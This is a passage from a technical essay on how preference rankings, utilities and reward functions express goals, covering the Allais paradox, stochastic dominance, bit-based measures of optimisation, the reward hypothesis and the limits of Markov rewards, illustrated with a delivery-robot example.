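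Even a ranking of lotteries doesn't allow comparisons between people. Doubling one sender's utilities doesn't change any of that sender's choices, but it can change which plan has the highest total when a firm adds two senders' utilities.

Both of the extra conditions have critics. Many people say they would not accept any chance of dying for \$10, which violates continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a \$10 bill. A sender who would not accept any risk of a broken vase for a faster delivery also violates continuity, and may be harder to persuade.

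The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, one of 100 tickets decides the prize:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$2,400 |
| B | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 |
| C | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$0 |
| D | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. Preferring B to A requires $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500)$, and preferring C to D requires the reverse inequality, so no utilities for the three prizes fit both preferences. One way to resolve the conflict is to describe the outcomes more finely, counting winning nothing after turning down a certain \$2,400 as a separate outcome that may be worse than simply winning nothing.

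### Stochastic dominance

Some choices under chance can be made from the ranking of states alone. Lottery $L$ *first-order stochastically dominates* lottery $M$ if, for every outcome $x$, the chance of getting $x$ or something better is at least as high under $L$ as under $M$. A road with a 50% chance of "on time", 30% of "late" and 20% of "undelivered" dominates the motorway. Neither the motorway nor the back road dominates the other, because the back road has a higher chance of "late or better" than the motorway but a lower chance of "on time".

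The MIT lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* (2010) prove that $L$ dominates $M$ exactly when every weakly increasing utility function gives $L$ at least as high an expected utility. With finitely many outcomes, numbered from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, the proof takes one line of algebra:

$$\sum_x L(x)\,u(x) = u(x_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} [u(x_k) - u(x_{k-1})] \cdot P_L(x_k \text{ or better}).$$

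The differences in square brackets are never negative, so higher chances of "$x_k$ or better" can't lower the total. If instead $M$ has the higher chance for some $k$, then $M$ has the higher total under a function that is 1 for $x_k$ and everything better, and 0 for the rest. Adding a small enough amount for each step up the ranking makes that function strictly increasing and keeps $M$'s total higher.

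A ranking of states therefore gives only an incomplete ranking of lotteries, with gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Gaps become more common as the number of outcomes grows. The probability that one of two uniformly random lotteries over $n$ outcomes dominates the other is $2/n$, which is two-thirds for three outcomes and a fifth for ten. Subtracting the probabilities in $M$ from those in $L$, from the worst outcome to the best, gives $n$ differences that add up to zero. $L$ dominates if their running total never rises above zero. If the differences are arranged in a circle, then apart from ties, which have probability zero, the running total stays at or below zero from exactly one starting point, the one just after its highest point. All $n$ starting points are equally likely, so $L$ dominates with probability $1/n$, and by symmetry so does $M$.

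When the outcomes are sums of money, knowing that someone is averse to risk settles some comparisons that the ranking alone leaves open. A risk-averse person has a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Such a person likes a certain \$50 at least as much as an even chance of \$40 or \$60, although neither option dominates the other. But this comparison depends on the distances between the sums, which a ranking doesn't include.

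Quantiles allow a complete ranking of lotteries without any utilities. The 10% quantile of a lottery is the result at which the total probability, counted from the worst result upwards, reaches 10%. The median is the 50% quantile. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, describe an earlier characterisation of quantiles by Chambers, based on ordinal covariance. This property means that applying an increasing function to the numbers attached to outcomes changes the quantile by the same function. An average has this property only for positive affine functions. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) treats the property as a matter of degree and compares risk measures by the set of transformations for which each has it.

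Quantile rules also have problems. Suppose repairs give the motorway a 51% chance of "on time" and a 49% chance of "undelivered". The motorway is better than the back road by the median but worse by the 10% quantile, so someone still has to choose the quantile, a number that isn't in the ranking. The median also ties this motorway with a road that has a 51% chance of "on time" and a 49% chance of "late", even though the second road is clearly better.

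### Rankings over time

A ranking of states doesn't determine a ranking of trajectories either, even when nothing is left to chance. Suppose a delivery service can be poor, fair or good on any day, and the firm has three plans for the next three days:

- **Steady:** fair, fair, fair
- **Rising:** poor, poor, good
- **Falling:** good, good, poor

| Rule for comparing plans | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
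| State on day 1 | falling > steady > rising |
| State on day 3 | rising > steady > falling |
| Worst state | steady > rising = falling |
| Best state | rising = falling > steady |
| Median state | falling > steady > rising |
| Sum of scores (0, 3, 4) | steady > falling > rising |
| Sum of scores (0, 1, 4) | falling > rising > steady |

Every rule here is consistent with the ranking "good > fair > poor". All of them would rank one plan at least as high as another if it were at least as good on every day, but each of these plans is worse than each of the others on at least one day.

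Many tasks have no last state, so the seemingly natural rule of judging by the last state does not cover them. Waiting until the system settles down would require a definition of "settled". A rule that things must never get worse would exclude a robot that drives back to the depot to charge its battery. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on allows averaging, but it treats every step up the ranking as equally large only for convenience. The discounted sum of rewards in reinforcement learning is another rule, and it also has limits.

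Alex Altair, a researcher who defines optimisation by an ordering of states, replies that states need not be combined across a trajectory, because how good the later states are makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If an agent values remembering that something happened, the memory is part of its later state. This deals with memories, but not with a homeowner who objects to the robot crossing the flower bed even if the flowers grow back and everyone forgets. It also doesn't specify which later moment counts. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page on the same approach, acknowledges that although an ordering is enough to tell whether a trajectory is rising, comparing how strongly two trajectories optimise typically also requires a probability measure or a utility function.

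### Measuring optimisation in bits

Altair's work belongs to a line of attempts to define optimisation by a ranking alone. The idea is that an optimiser is whatever pushes the world into states high up some ordering. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how hard it pushes. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2. The second best of eight outcomes gives $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits, the best gives 3 and the worst gives 0. If the outcomes aren't equally likely to begin with, the formula is

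$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x),$$

where $P$ is a baseline, the probability in the absence of any optimiser. Ten bits then means that a result this good would have come about by chance about once in a thousand tries.

The measure in bits has one clear advantage over expected utility when an ordering contains infinitely many ever-worse states. If the utilities of those states fall without limit, their average can be meaningless. Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* (2023) points out that such states cause no trouble for the measure in bits, because their total probability is bounded.

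Yudkowsky applied the measure to outcomes that had already occurred, and suggested that judging a plan with uncertain results requires a utility function. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) extends the measure to actions by averaging the bits over an action's possible results. With three outcomes and a uniform baseline, "undelivered" scores 0 bits, "late" scores $-\log_2(2/3)$, or about 0.58, and "on time" scores $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58. The back road scores 0.58 bits and the motorway scores half of 1.58, or 0.79. But if the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the back road has the higher expected utility, at 3 compared with 2 for the motorway.

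Leaving the result to the baseline also scores higher than taking the back road, with an average of (0 + 0.58 + 1.58)/3, or 0.72 bits. A robot that guarantees a late delivery raises the expected utility from 2.33 to 3 but lowers its score in bits.

This happens because averaging bits treats them as utilities, and the baseline determines how many bits each outcome gets. Suppose the baseline probabilities of "undelivered", "late" and "on time" were 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The three outcomes would then score 0, 3 and 4 bits. With a baseline of 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16, they would score 0, 1 and 4. Any finite list of utilities that starts at 0 and rises can come from some baseline. The measure therefore still uses numerical utilities, but it derives them from how rare each outcome is, which has no fixed connection with how much anyone wants that outcome.

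The baseline is also hard to pin down. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* object that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that working out the right baseline for each place is most of the problem of measuring how hard a task is. They also imagine two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet the measure assigns vastly more bits to pressing the first. Another commenter worries that anyone who completely understood an optimiser would never be surprised by its results, and so would have to say that it optimised nothing. Altair answers that the baseline describes what one would expect if no optimiser were present, so learning how the optimiser works shouldn't change it. That seems right, but it requires a model of the world with only the optimiser removed, and there is no general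 method for building one.

### Do optimisers need utilities, or only agents?

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argues that optimisation needs only an ordering of states, whereas an agent needs a utility function because it has to choose between actions with uncertain results. In his example, the states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action leads to B with probability 30% and D with probability 70%. Another leads to A with probability 40% and E with probability 60%. Neither lottery dominates, so the choice depends on how much better each state is than the one below it, which the ordering leaves out. A commenter replies that an agent could pick one of the two at random. The agent would then be acting without having compared them.

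Altair holds that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, never involves such a choice, since it only moves in the direction that lowers a number. Calculus partly supports this. If $f$ is a function with positive slope, the gradients of $f(\text{loss})$ and of the loss point in the same direction, and only the length of the step changes. But the loss is usually an average over many examples, and changing the error measure inside the average changes the direction, as the predictions of 2 and 4 hours show. Gradient descent can work from an ordering of parameter settings alone because someone has already used numbers to weigh the examples against each other.

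Critics of the ordinal approach go further, arguing that most environments that matter are uncertain, at least for anyone acting in them, so comparing two optimisers will usually mean comparing lotteries. One can convert ranks into bits and add up the expected bits over time, but that is ordinary reward maximisation, and the critics doubt that the ordinal definition then contributes much. Altair replies that he works entirely with deterministic systems. An ordering is enough to recognise that such a system is moving up the ranking, but the critics have a stronger case when the aim is to rank optimisers by strength.

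### What a measure based on utilities would have to be

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also looks for a measure that uses utilities, so that reaching the second best of three outcomes counts for more if it is nearly as good as the best. One candidate replaces the baseline probability of outcomes at least as good as the one reached with those outcomes' share of baseline expected utility, where utility is measured from the worst outcome. With utilities (0, 3, 4) and a uniform baseline, "late" scores 0 bits and "on time" scores $\log_2(7/4)$, or about 0.81 bits.

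The flaw is that the scores depend on the worst outcome, even if it can't happen. Adding a disaster with utility −1,000 and probability zero changes the scores to 0.58 and 1.58, almost exactly Yudkowsky's. The formula approaches the purely ordinal measure as the disaster gets worse, although *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low.

A more systematic approach is to list what the measure should do. Let $p$ be the baseline, $q$ the probabilities of outcomes after some action, and $u$ a utility function that doesn't score every outcome the same. Six conditions look reasonable:

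1. The measure varies continuously with $p$, $q$ and $u$.
2. Multiplying $u$ by a positive constant makes no difference.
3. Adding a constant to $u$ makes no difference.
4. The measure is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. Actions with higher expected utility get higher scores.
6. A random mixture of two actions gets the corresponding average of their scores.

Any measure that meets all six conditions is only a rescaled expected utility, measured from the baseline $p$. By condition 6, it is the average under $q$ of some score $v(x)$ for each outcome. By condition 5, $v$ ranks lotteries as $u$ does, so $v$ is a positive affine transformation of $u$ by the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. By condition 4, the average of $v$ under $p$ is zero, so the measure must equal $\alpha\,(E_q u - E_p u)$, where $E_q u$ is the expected utility under $q$ and the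 positive factor $\alpha$ may depend on $p$ and $u$. One choice of $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the range of $u$. With utilities (0, 3, 4), this gives the back road 0.17 and the motorway −0.08.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, proposed giving up condition 6. His measure asks for the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as well as the action:

$$\min_{r} \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{r(x)} \quad \text{over all } r \text{ with } E_r u \geq E_q u.$$

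The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the back road, the smallest disturbance of the uniform baseline moves the probabilities of "undelivered", "late" and "on time" to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. That distribution has an expected utility of 3, the same as a certain late delivery. The divergence is 0.14 bits. The motorway leaves things worse than the baseline, so its score is negative, at −0.02 bits, and equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back up. Garrabrant's measure therefore ranks the two roads in the same order as expected utility does, and changes in effort that achieve nothing do not raise the score.

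Awkwardly, an action certain to produce the best outcome gets an infinite score whenever the baseline leaves any chance of another outcome, because only a distribution that guarantees the best outcome does as well. Giving up condition 6 also means that an action's score is no longer an average of the scores for its possible results.

One could instead question conditions 4 and 5. For someone who wants to maximise income, condition 5 scores a menial job above a successful armed robbery if the job pays more, although the robbery may be much harder to pull off. Measures of difficulty and success are probably different things, and the word "optimisation" covers both.

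*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as something that takes a value function, an initial distribution over states as a baseline, and a level of power $k$, and returns a new distribution. At $k = 0$ the distribution stays the same, and as $k$ grows the probability concentrates on the states with the highest values. One simple optimiser multiplies each state's probability by $2^{k u(x)}$ and rescales. The utilities (0, 3, 4) and (0, 1, 4) rank three states the same way, but from a uniform start with $k = 1$, the first gives the best state a probability of 64% and the second gives it 84%. Both figures approach 100% as $k$ rises without limit, so the ranking alone determines where an unlimited optimiser ends up, but not how a limited one distributes probability.

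### Systems that move towards a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system without using utilities or improbability. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of *target configurations* from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system, and so is a building site with its workers, who will rebuild a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not, because nothing returns it to its old orbit after a nudge.

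Flint's computing example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program runs, the next steps will correct it. With Flint's step size of 0.001, any positive estimate below about 15.8 leads to $\sqrt{2}$, but an estimate of −1 leads to $-\sqrt{2}$. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint's description of it as every number the computer can store. The objective function gives both roots the same value, but the stated goal was the positive root, so whether the program meets the goal depends on where it starts.

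Besides robustness, Flint describes systems by two properties. *Duality* is how far the part that optimises can be separated from the part it acts on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but a tree can't be divided this way. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers can redirect the robot, but no comparable change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

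Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is, while Flint looks at whether the system would still reach it after a disturbance. Flint's definition needs no baseline, but it depends on how the system changes over time. A program that minimises a function by solving an equation in a single step has no trajectory to disturb, but critics of the definition think it should still count as an optimiser.

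Both approaches need some way to exclude trivial targets. *Defining optimization*, from the same wiki as *Order-theoretic optimization*, notes that one could call any trajectory optimal by declaring its exact result to be the target. It also gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a small region but isn't an optimiser in any ordinary sense. Yudkowsky suggests that attributing preferences to a system is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what the system does. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, ranking that exact sequence first gives the result 30 bits of optimisation, but stating the ranking also takes about 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter.

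A target set, like a goal stated as a target, puts states in only two tiers. If the target is the largest possible number of dogs, a system that reliably ends up one dog short never reaches it. A series of nested target sets, each with a slightly lower standard, could give credit for near misses. But such a series is itself a ranking, and it still provides no way to weigh an almost certain near miss against a small chance of success.

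## Which goals can a reward function express?

Reinforcement learning ranks histories by their discounted sum of rewards, and many researchers in the field assume that this can express any goal. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward may be a function of. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out to specify both.

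### Making the hypothesis precise

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over finite histories, where each step of a history is an observation and an action. The ranking does not mention the environment, which only limits the histories that a policy can produce. One policy ranks at least as high as another if, from some length onwards, its lottery over histories of every length ranks at least as high. (Two policies that swap places for ever are therefore unranked.)

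A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each step, and the discount $\gamma$ may also vary from step to step. Such a reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that for every goal, some $r$ and $\gamma$ rank all policies in the same order as the goal does.

If rewards could depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions would be enough. They give each history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, and the reward for adding a step can be the increase in utility. But computing that reward may require remembering the entire history. Markov rewards, which don't need this memory, require a fifth condition.

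### Temporal indifference

The fifth condition compares the sizes of preferences. Stating such a comparison does not require numbers. "A is better than B by as much as C is better than D" means that an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C.

Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with the step $t$ added at the start. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires that each step $t$ have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

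$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

Putting $t$ in front of any two lotteries multiplies the gap between them by $\gamma(t)$. Suppose $t$ is a wait at a red light and $\gamma(t) = 1$. If a coin toss will decide between a good delivery and a bad one, the sender doesn't mind which of them the wait comes before.

The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that a ranking of lotteries meets all five conditions if and only if it ranks them by the expected value of some $u$ that gives the empty history 0 and satisfies

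$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

For a history of three steps, this gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$, which is the usual discounted return when $\gamma$ is constant.

The proof starts with the utility function that the first four conditions provide, shifted by a constant so that the empty history has utility zero. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. When $A$ is the history $h$ and $B$ is the empty history, the fifth condition reduces to the recursion. Conversely, the recursion implies that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ equals $r(t)$ for every $A$. This expression therefore has the same value for $A$ and $B$, and rearranging that equality gives the fifth condition.

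Each condition excludes some goals:

| Condition | A goal that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Completeness | One that leaves the Fabergé egg and the wedding album unranked |
| Transitivity | "Take whichever route is better on two of the three criteria" |
| Independence | "Deliver as many parcels as possible on at most 10 litres of fuel per trip, on average" |
| Continuity | "Deliver quickly, but accept no risk at all of breaking the vase" |
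| Temporal γ-indifference | "In the afternoon, take the road you did not take in the morning" |

The limit $\gamma(t) \leq 1$ also excludes steps that make later choices matter more. If the robot has loaded a vase instead of an envelope, the difference between careful and careless driving may matter ten times as much, which would require $\gamma(t) = 10$. If $\gamma(t)$ could be any positive number, the fifth condition would be equivalent to a simpler one that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed earlier: adding the same step to the front of two lotteries never changes which ranks higher.

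### Different actions in two states

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a small example of a goal that no Markov reward expresses. The task has two states and two actions, and requires a different action in each state. Suppose the robot makes a morning round and an afternoon round, each by the north road or the south road, and the firm wants photographs of both roads every day. The policies "north, then south" (NS) and "south, then north" (SN) are acceptable, but NN and SS are not.

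Let $m_N$ and $m_S$ be the discounted totals from taking the north or south road every morning, and $a_N$ and $a_S$ the totals for the afternoons. The return $V$ of each policy is one morning total plus one afternoon total, so

$$V(NS) + V(SN) = m_N + a_S + m_S + a_N = V(NN) + V(SS).$$

If NS and SN are both optimal, with return $M$, then the right-hand side is $2M$. Neither NN nor SS can have a return above $M$, so both must have return $M$, and all four policies are optimal. The equation also rules out ranking both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, even when the two acceptable policies have different returns.

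Here the robot alternates between the two states whatever it does, but the result holds no matter what effects the actions have or what the discount factor is. The best return available from a state doesn't depend on how the robot got there. So if both acceptable policies are optimal and visit both states, both actions are optimal in each state, and every combination of actions is optimal. If an acceptable policy never visits one of the states, changing its action there produces an unacceptable policy with the same return.

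The example violates temporal indifference because the firm prefers an afternoon on the south road after a morning on the north road, and an afternoon on the north road after a morning on the south road. A discount can shrink the difference in value between the two afternoons, but it can't reverse their ranking.

The firm could settle for one of the acceptable policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state, there is a reward that makes it optimal. A reward of 1 for going north in the morning and 1 for going south in the afternoon makes NS optimal. But if roadworks then close the north road every morning, the robot will go south twice, even though SN is still available.

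Such failures are not limited to contrived cases. The return of any policy is

$$V = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and the *visit frequency* $\rho(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. A reward can therefore rank policies only by a weighted sum of their visit frequencies. Abel and colleagues use this to turn the search for a suitable reward into a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and sets of very different policies were the hardest to express.

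They also give an example in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward function separates the two. A firm might likewise care whether its robot would stop for a child, even if no child ever steps into the road. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by definition, since both policies produce the same histories.

### Priorities, limits and risk

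Many goals combine several rewards, such as one for a parcel's condition and one for speed. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward ranks all policies as the combined goal does, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A goal that gives condition strict priority over speed is not a weighted sum, so no single reward expresses it except in degenerate cases, such as when both rewards already rank all policies identically. The same is true of maximizing the lowest of several scores.

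If expected condition and speed could take only finitely many values, a large enough weight on one could give it strict priority over the other. No weight is large enough here, because policies may choose at random, which lets their expected condition and speed vary continuously. If the environment is finite and only deterministic policies matter, there are finitely many policies to rank, and a large enough weight does reproduce the strict priority.

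The fuel limit fails for a different reason. Suppose a long trip delivers 8 parcels on 12 litres, a medium trip delivers 5 on 10 litres, and a short trip delivers 1 on 6 litres. The medium trip ranks above the long trip because the long trip exceeds the fuel limit. If the robot makes the short trip half the time, combining it with the long trip averages 4.5 parcels on 9 litres, and combining it with the medium trip averages 3 parcels on 8 litres. Both plans meet the limit, so the plan with the long trip now ranks higher, and this reversal violates independence.

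The best plan is to make the long trip two-thirds of the time and the short trip one-third, which delivers about 5.67 parcels on exactly 10 litres. A reward of 1 per parcel minus 7/6 per litre makes this plan optimal, since the long and short trips each earn −6 and the medium trip earns −6.67. But it makes every other mixture of long and short trips optimal too, including always making the long trip, which exceeds the limit.

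Risk aversion is harder to classify. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model this preference by applying a concave function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the reward can't have the same effect if the old and new rewards share a constant discount factor of at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank every conceivable history alike, one return is a positive affine transformation of the other, so neither can be a curved function of the other.

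A Markov reward can express some aversion to risk if its discount varies from step to step. Suppose a sender gives $n$ on-time parcels a utility of $1 - 2^{-n}$, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. The sender prefers one certain delivery, worth 0.5, to an even chance of two or none, worth 0.375. A Markov reward expresses this preference if each on-time delivery gives a reward of 1/2 and halves all later rewards, while other steps give no reward and leave later rewards unchanged. But if the utility is $\sqrt{n}$, the second parcel is worth 0.41 times the first and the third is worth 0.77 times the second, so no single discount factor for a delivery fits both.

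Skalse and Abate also describe *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one known environment, some reward ranks all policies correctly, because a programmer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But if the goal really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in every environment. This matters when developers train a robot in a simulator and use it elsewhere, where a one-way street may have cut off the route back.

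### Richer ways to specify an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. They counted one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering the other can. Their comparison covers policies whose choices depend only on the current state.

| What the designer specifies | What it adds to a Markov reward | Main cost |
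|---|---|---|
| Several rewards and a function that combines their expected returns | Limits on averages | Full generality may need a reward for every transition |
| Any function of visit frequencies | The same range of policy orderings | No efficient general method known |
| A number for each whole history | Goals that depend on earlier events | The number of histories grows exponentially with their length |
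| A direct ranking of lotteries over histories | Strict priorities | There may be no score to increase |
| A direct ranking of policies | Every ordering, including preferences about unreachable states | Someone must supply the ranking |

Using several rewards can solve the two-road problem. One reward counts trips on the north road and another counts those on the south road, and a policy is acceptable if it averages at least one of each per day. NS and SN pass, while NN and SS fail. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. The method is less reliable when policies can be random. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip also averages one trip per day on each road, so it passes, but it misses one road on half of all days.

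This approach may need as many rewards as there are combinations of a state, an action and a next state, which is 400 for 10 states and 4 actions. Subramani and colleagues prove that with that many rewards, it can produce exactly the same policy orderings as arbitrary functions of visit frequencies.

Scoring whole histories solves the problem of the roads, since a day with both roads can score 1 and any other day 0. But it can't express "be on time with probability at least one-half, and ignore any improvement beyond that", because an expected score that rewards punctual histories keeps rising as they become more likely. A function of visit frequencies can express this threshold and every policy ordering that scores for histories produce.

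That is surprising, because visit frequencies record how often things happen, not in what order. The result depends on restricting policies to those that depend only on the current state, because the visit frequencies of such policies determine their lottery over histories. The coin-tossing robot uses each road half the time in each round, and so does a robot that tosses a coin to choose its morning road and takes the other in the afternoon. Only the second robot photographs both roads every day. Their visit frequencies are identical, so no function of those frequencies can distinguish them once policies can use memory.

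More specialised languages also fail to express some goals. *Linear temporal logic* describes events with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each of its formulas is either true or false of a history, so in a deterministic environment a formula can't put three deterministic policies in a strict order. A long-run average of rewards can do that, but it ignores anything that happens only in the first thousand steps.

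Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive options are intractable in general, though they did not measure how tractability falls as expressiveness rises. Particular cases can be manageable. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and some risk-averse goals, and they propose gradient methods for any smooth function of several expected returns. A *reward machine* lets the reward depend on a small, finite memory of past events, which is enough for the two roads and requires much less computation than scoring every history.

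### The Direct Preference Process

An optimiser can also work from a ranking of lotteries without converting it to rewards. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) defines a *Direct Preference Process* as finite sets of observations and actions, a time limit, an environment, and a preference relation on lotteries over complete histories. In one of the paper's examples, the observations are a user's messages and the actions are a language model's replies. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, its lottery ranks at least as high as that of any other policy.

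A reward function can express the preferences if and only if they meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. No fifth condition is needed because the reward here may depend on the whole history. An optimal policy can exist even when those conditions fail. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of an unacceptable risk, such as breaking the vase. Plans with no chance of breakage rank above all others and are ordered by expected utility. The rest are ordered only by their chance of breakage. This ranking violates two of the conditions, continuity and independence, so no reward function can express it.

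A robot can still plan for this goal one step at a time. The preferences are complete and transitive, and they have a weaker property called *consistency*: if $B$ ranks at least as high as $A$, then mixing each with the same third lottery never puts $A$'s mixture strictly ahead. Consistency ensures that improving what happens after one observation never makes the whole plan worse, so the robot can choose the best action for each possible last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start.

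The limit on average fuel lacks this property. Replacing a long trip with a medium one improves a plan that consists only of that trip, but worsens a plan in which the robot makes short trips half the time. The best choice in one situation depends on what the robot would do in others, so planning backwards from the last step can fail. Violating the conditions for a reward therefore matters less for some goals than for others.

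### Does a larger state rescue the reward hypothesis?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) urge researchers to be open to ways of expressing goals other than reward. They accept that the reward hypothesis has been very productive but object to treating it as a default. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five conditions, often without noticing. Completeness, for example, requires happiness and justice to be comparable, which some philosophers deny, and independence conflicts with the choices many people make in Allais's lotteries.

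Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that many of the counterexamples describe the state too narrowly. If the afternoon state includes the road taken that morning, a reward of 1 for taking the other road expresses the firm's goal. If the state includes the number of parcels delivered so far, the reward for each delivery can be the increase in $\sqrt{n}$. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by making the reward depend on the designer's observations, which can include more than the agent's.

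This reply works well for goals that depend on history, but a larger state takes longer to learn about. With 10 observations and 4 actions, there are about $10^{32}$ possible histories of 20 steps, so the memory has to be selective. If the designer keeps the record and the robot can't see it, the same afternoon choice will sometimes earn reward and sometimes not, which causes problems for learning methods that estimate one value for each state and action. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead starts from preferences over full histories and gives conditions under which they still allow step-by-step evaluation. It uses this result as the basis for reducing the state.

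A larger state can fix only failures of the fifth condition. The other four concern lotteries over whole histories, and recording more of a history doesn't make an incomplete ranking complete or a strict priority continuous.

Bowling and colleagues' own example of risk shows the limit of the reply. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total minus a large penalty for variance, so the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it has just received, which makes the total always 1. They attribute the problem to temporal indifference and say that a larger state overcomes it. Some reward function does make this policy optimal if the state includes the first number. But a penalty for variance also violates independence. If the penalty equals the variance, a certain 3 ranks above a certain 2, but the order reverses when each is mixed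 with an even chance of 0. An even chance of 3 or 0 scores 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, while an even chance of 2 or 0 scores 1 − 1 = 0. No reward function ranks all such lotteries correctly, however much the state records.

The description of each outcome can also include the risks that preceded it, as some philosophers do to reconcile Allais's lotteries with independence. If an outcome may include every probability the agent faced, a single reward at the end can reproduce any numerical score for policies. The hypothesis then excludes very little, and the reward gives the agent almost no guidance before the end.

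In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a reward as a way of writing a goal down, and the preferences it represents as the goal's meaning. This distinction makes the dispute easier to settle in practice. Two ways of writing a goal can have nearly the same meaning and still differ in usefulness. For example, "cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less". Markov rewards are popular largely because they make planning efficient. That is a good reason to use one that ranks the policies correctly, but efficient planning is not evidence that the ranking is correct.

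## When do two reward functions rank all policies alike?

If one Markov reward expresses a goal, so do infinitely many others. Two rewards can rank every policy in the same order even if they have hardly a number in common. Rewards that look almost identical can also rank the policies in opposite orders. An exact test determines whether two rewards rank all policies alike. It is analogous to the test for utilities over lotteries, which rank all lotteries alike exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, except that the result for rewards depends on the environment.

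### Visit counts

A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by its visit frequencies. If the reward $R(s,a,s')$ may also depend on the state $s'$ that an action leads to, those frequencies have to be split up by next state. Write $\rho_\pi(s,a,s')$ for the resulting *discounted visit count* under policy $\pi$, in which a transition at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,s'} \rho_\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s').$$

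A policy's expected return is the inner product of its visit counts and the rewards. The visit counts depend only on the policy and the environment, and the rewards depend only on what the programmer wrote.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot gets 10 for reaching the customer's door. From the depot it can take a toll road straight to the door, for a reward of 9.5 after the toll, or cross a bridge first. The bridge route has a count of 1 for "depot to bridge" and 0.9 for "bridge to door", so its return is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 9.5 for the toll road.

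### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

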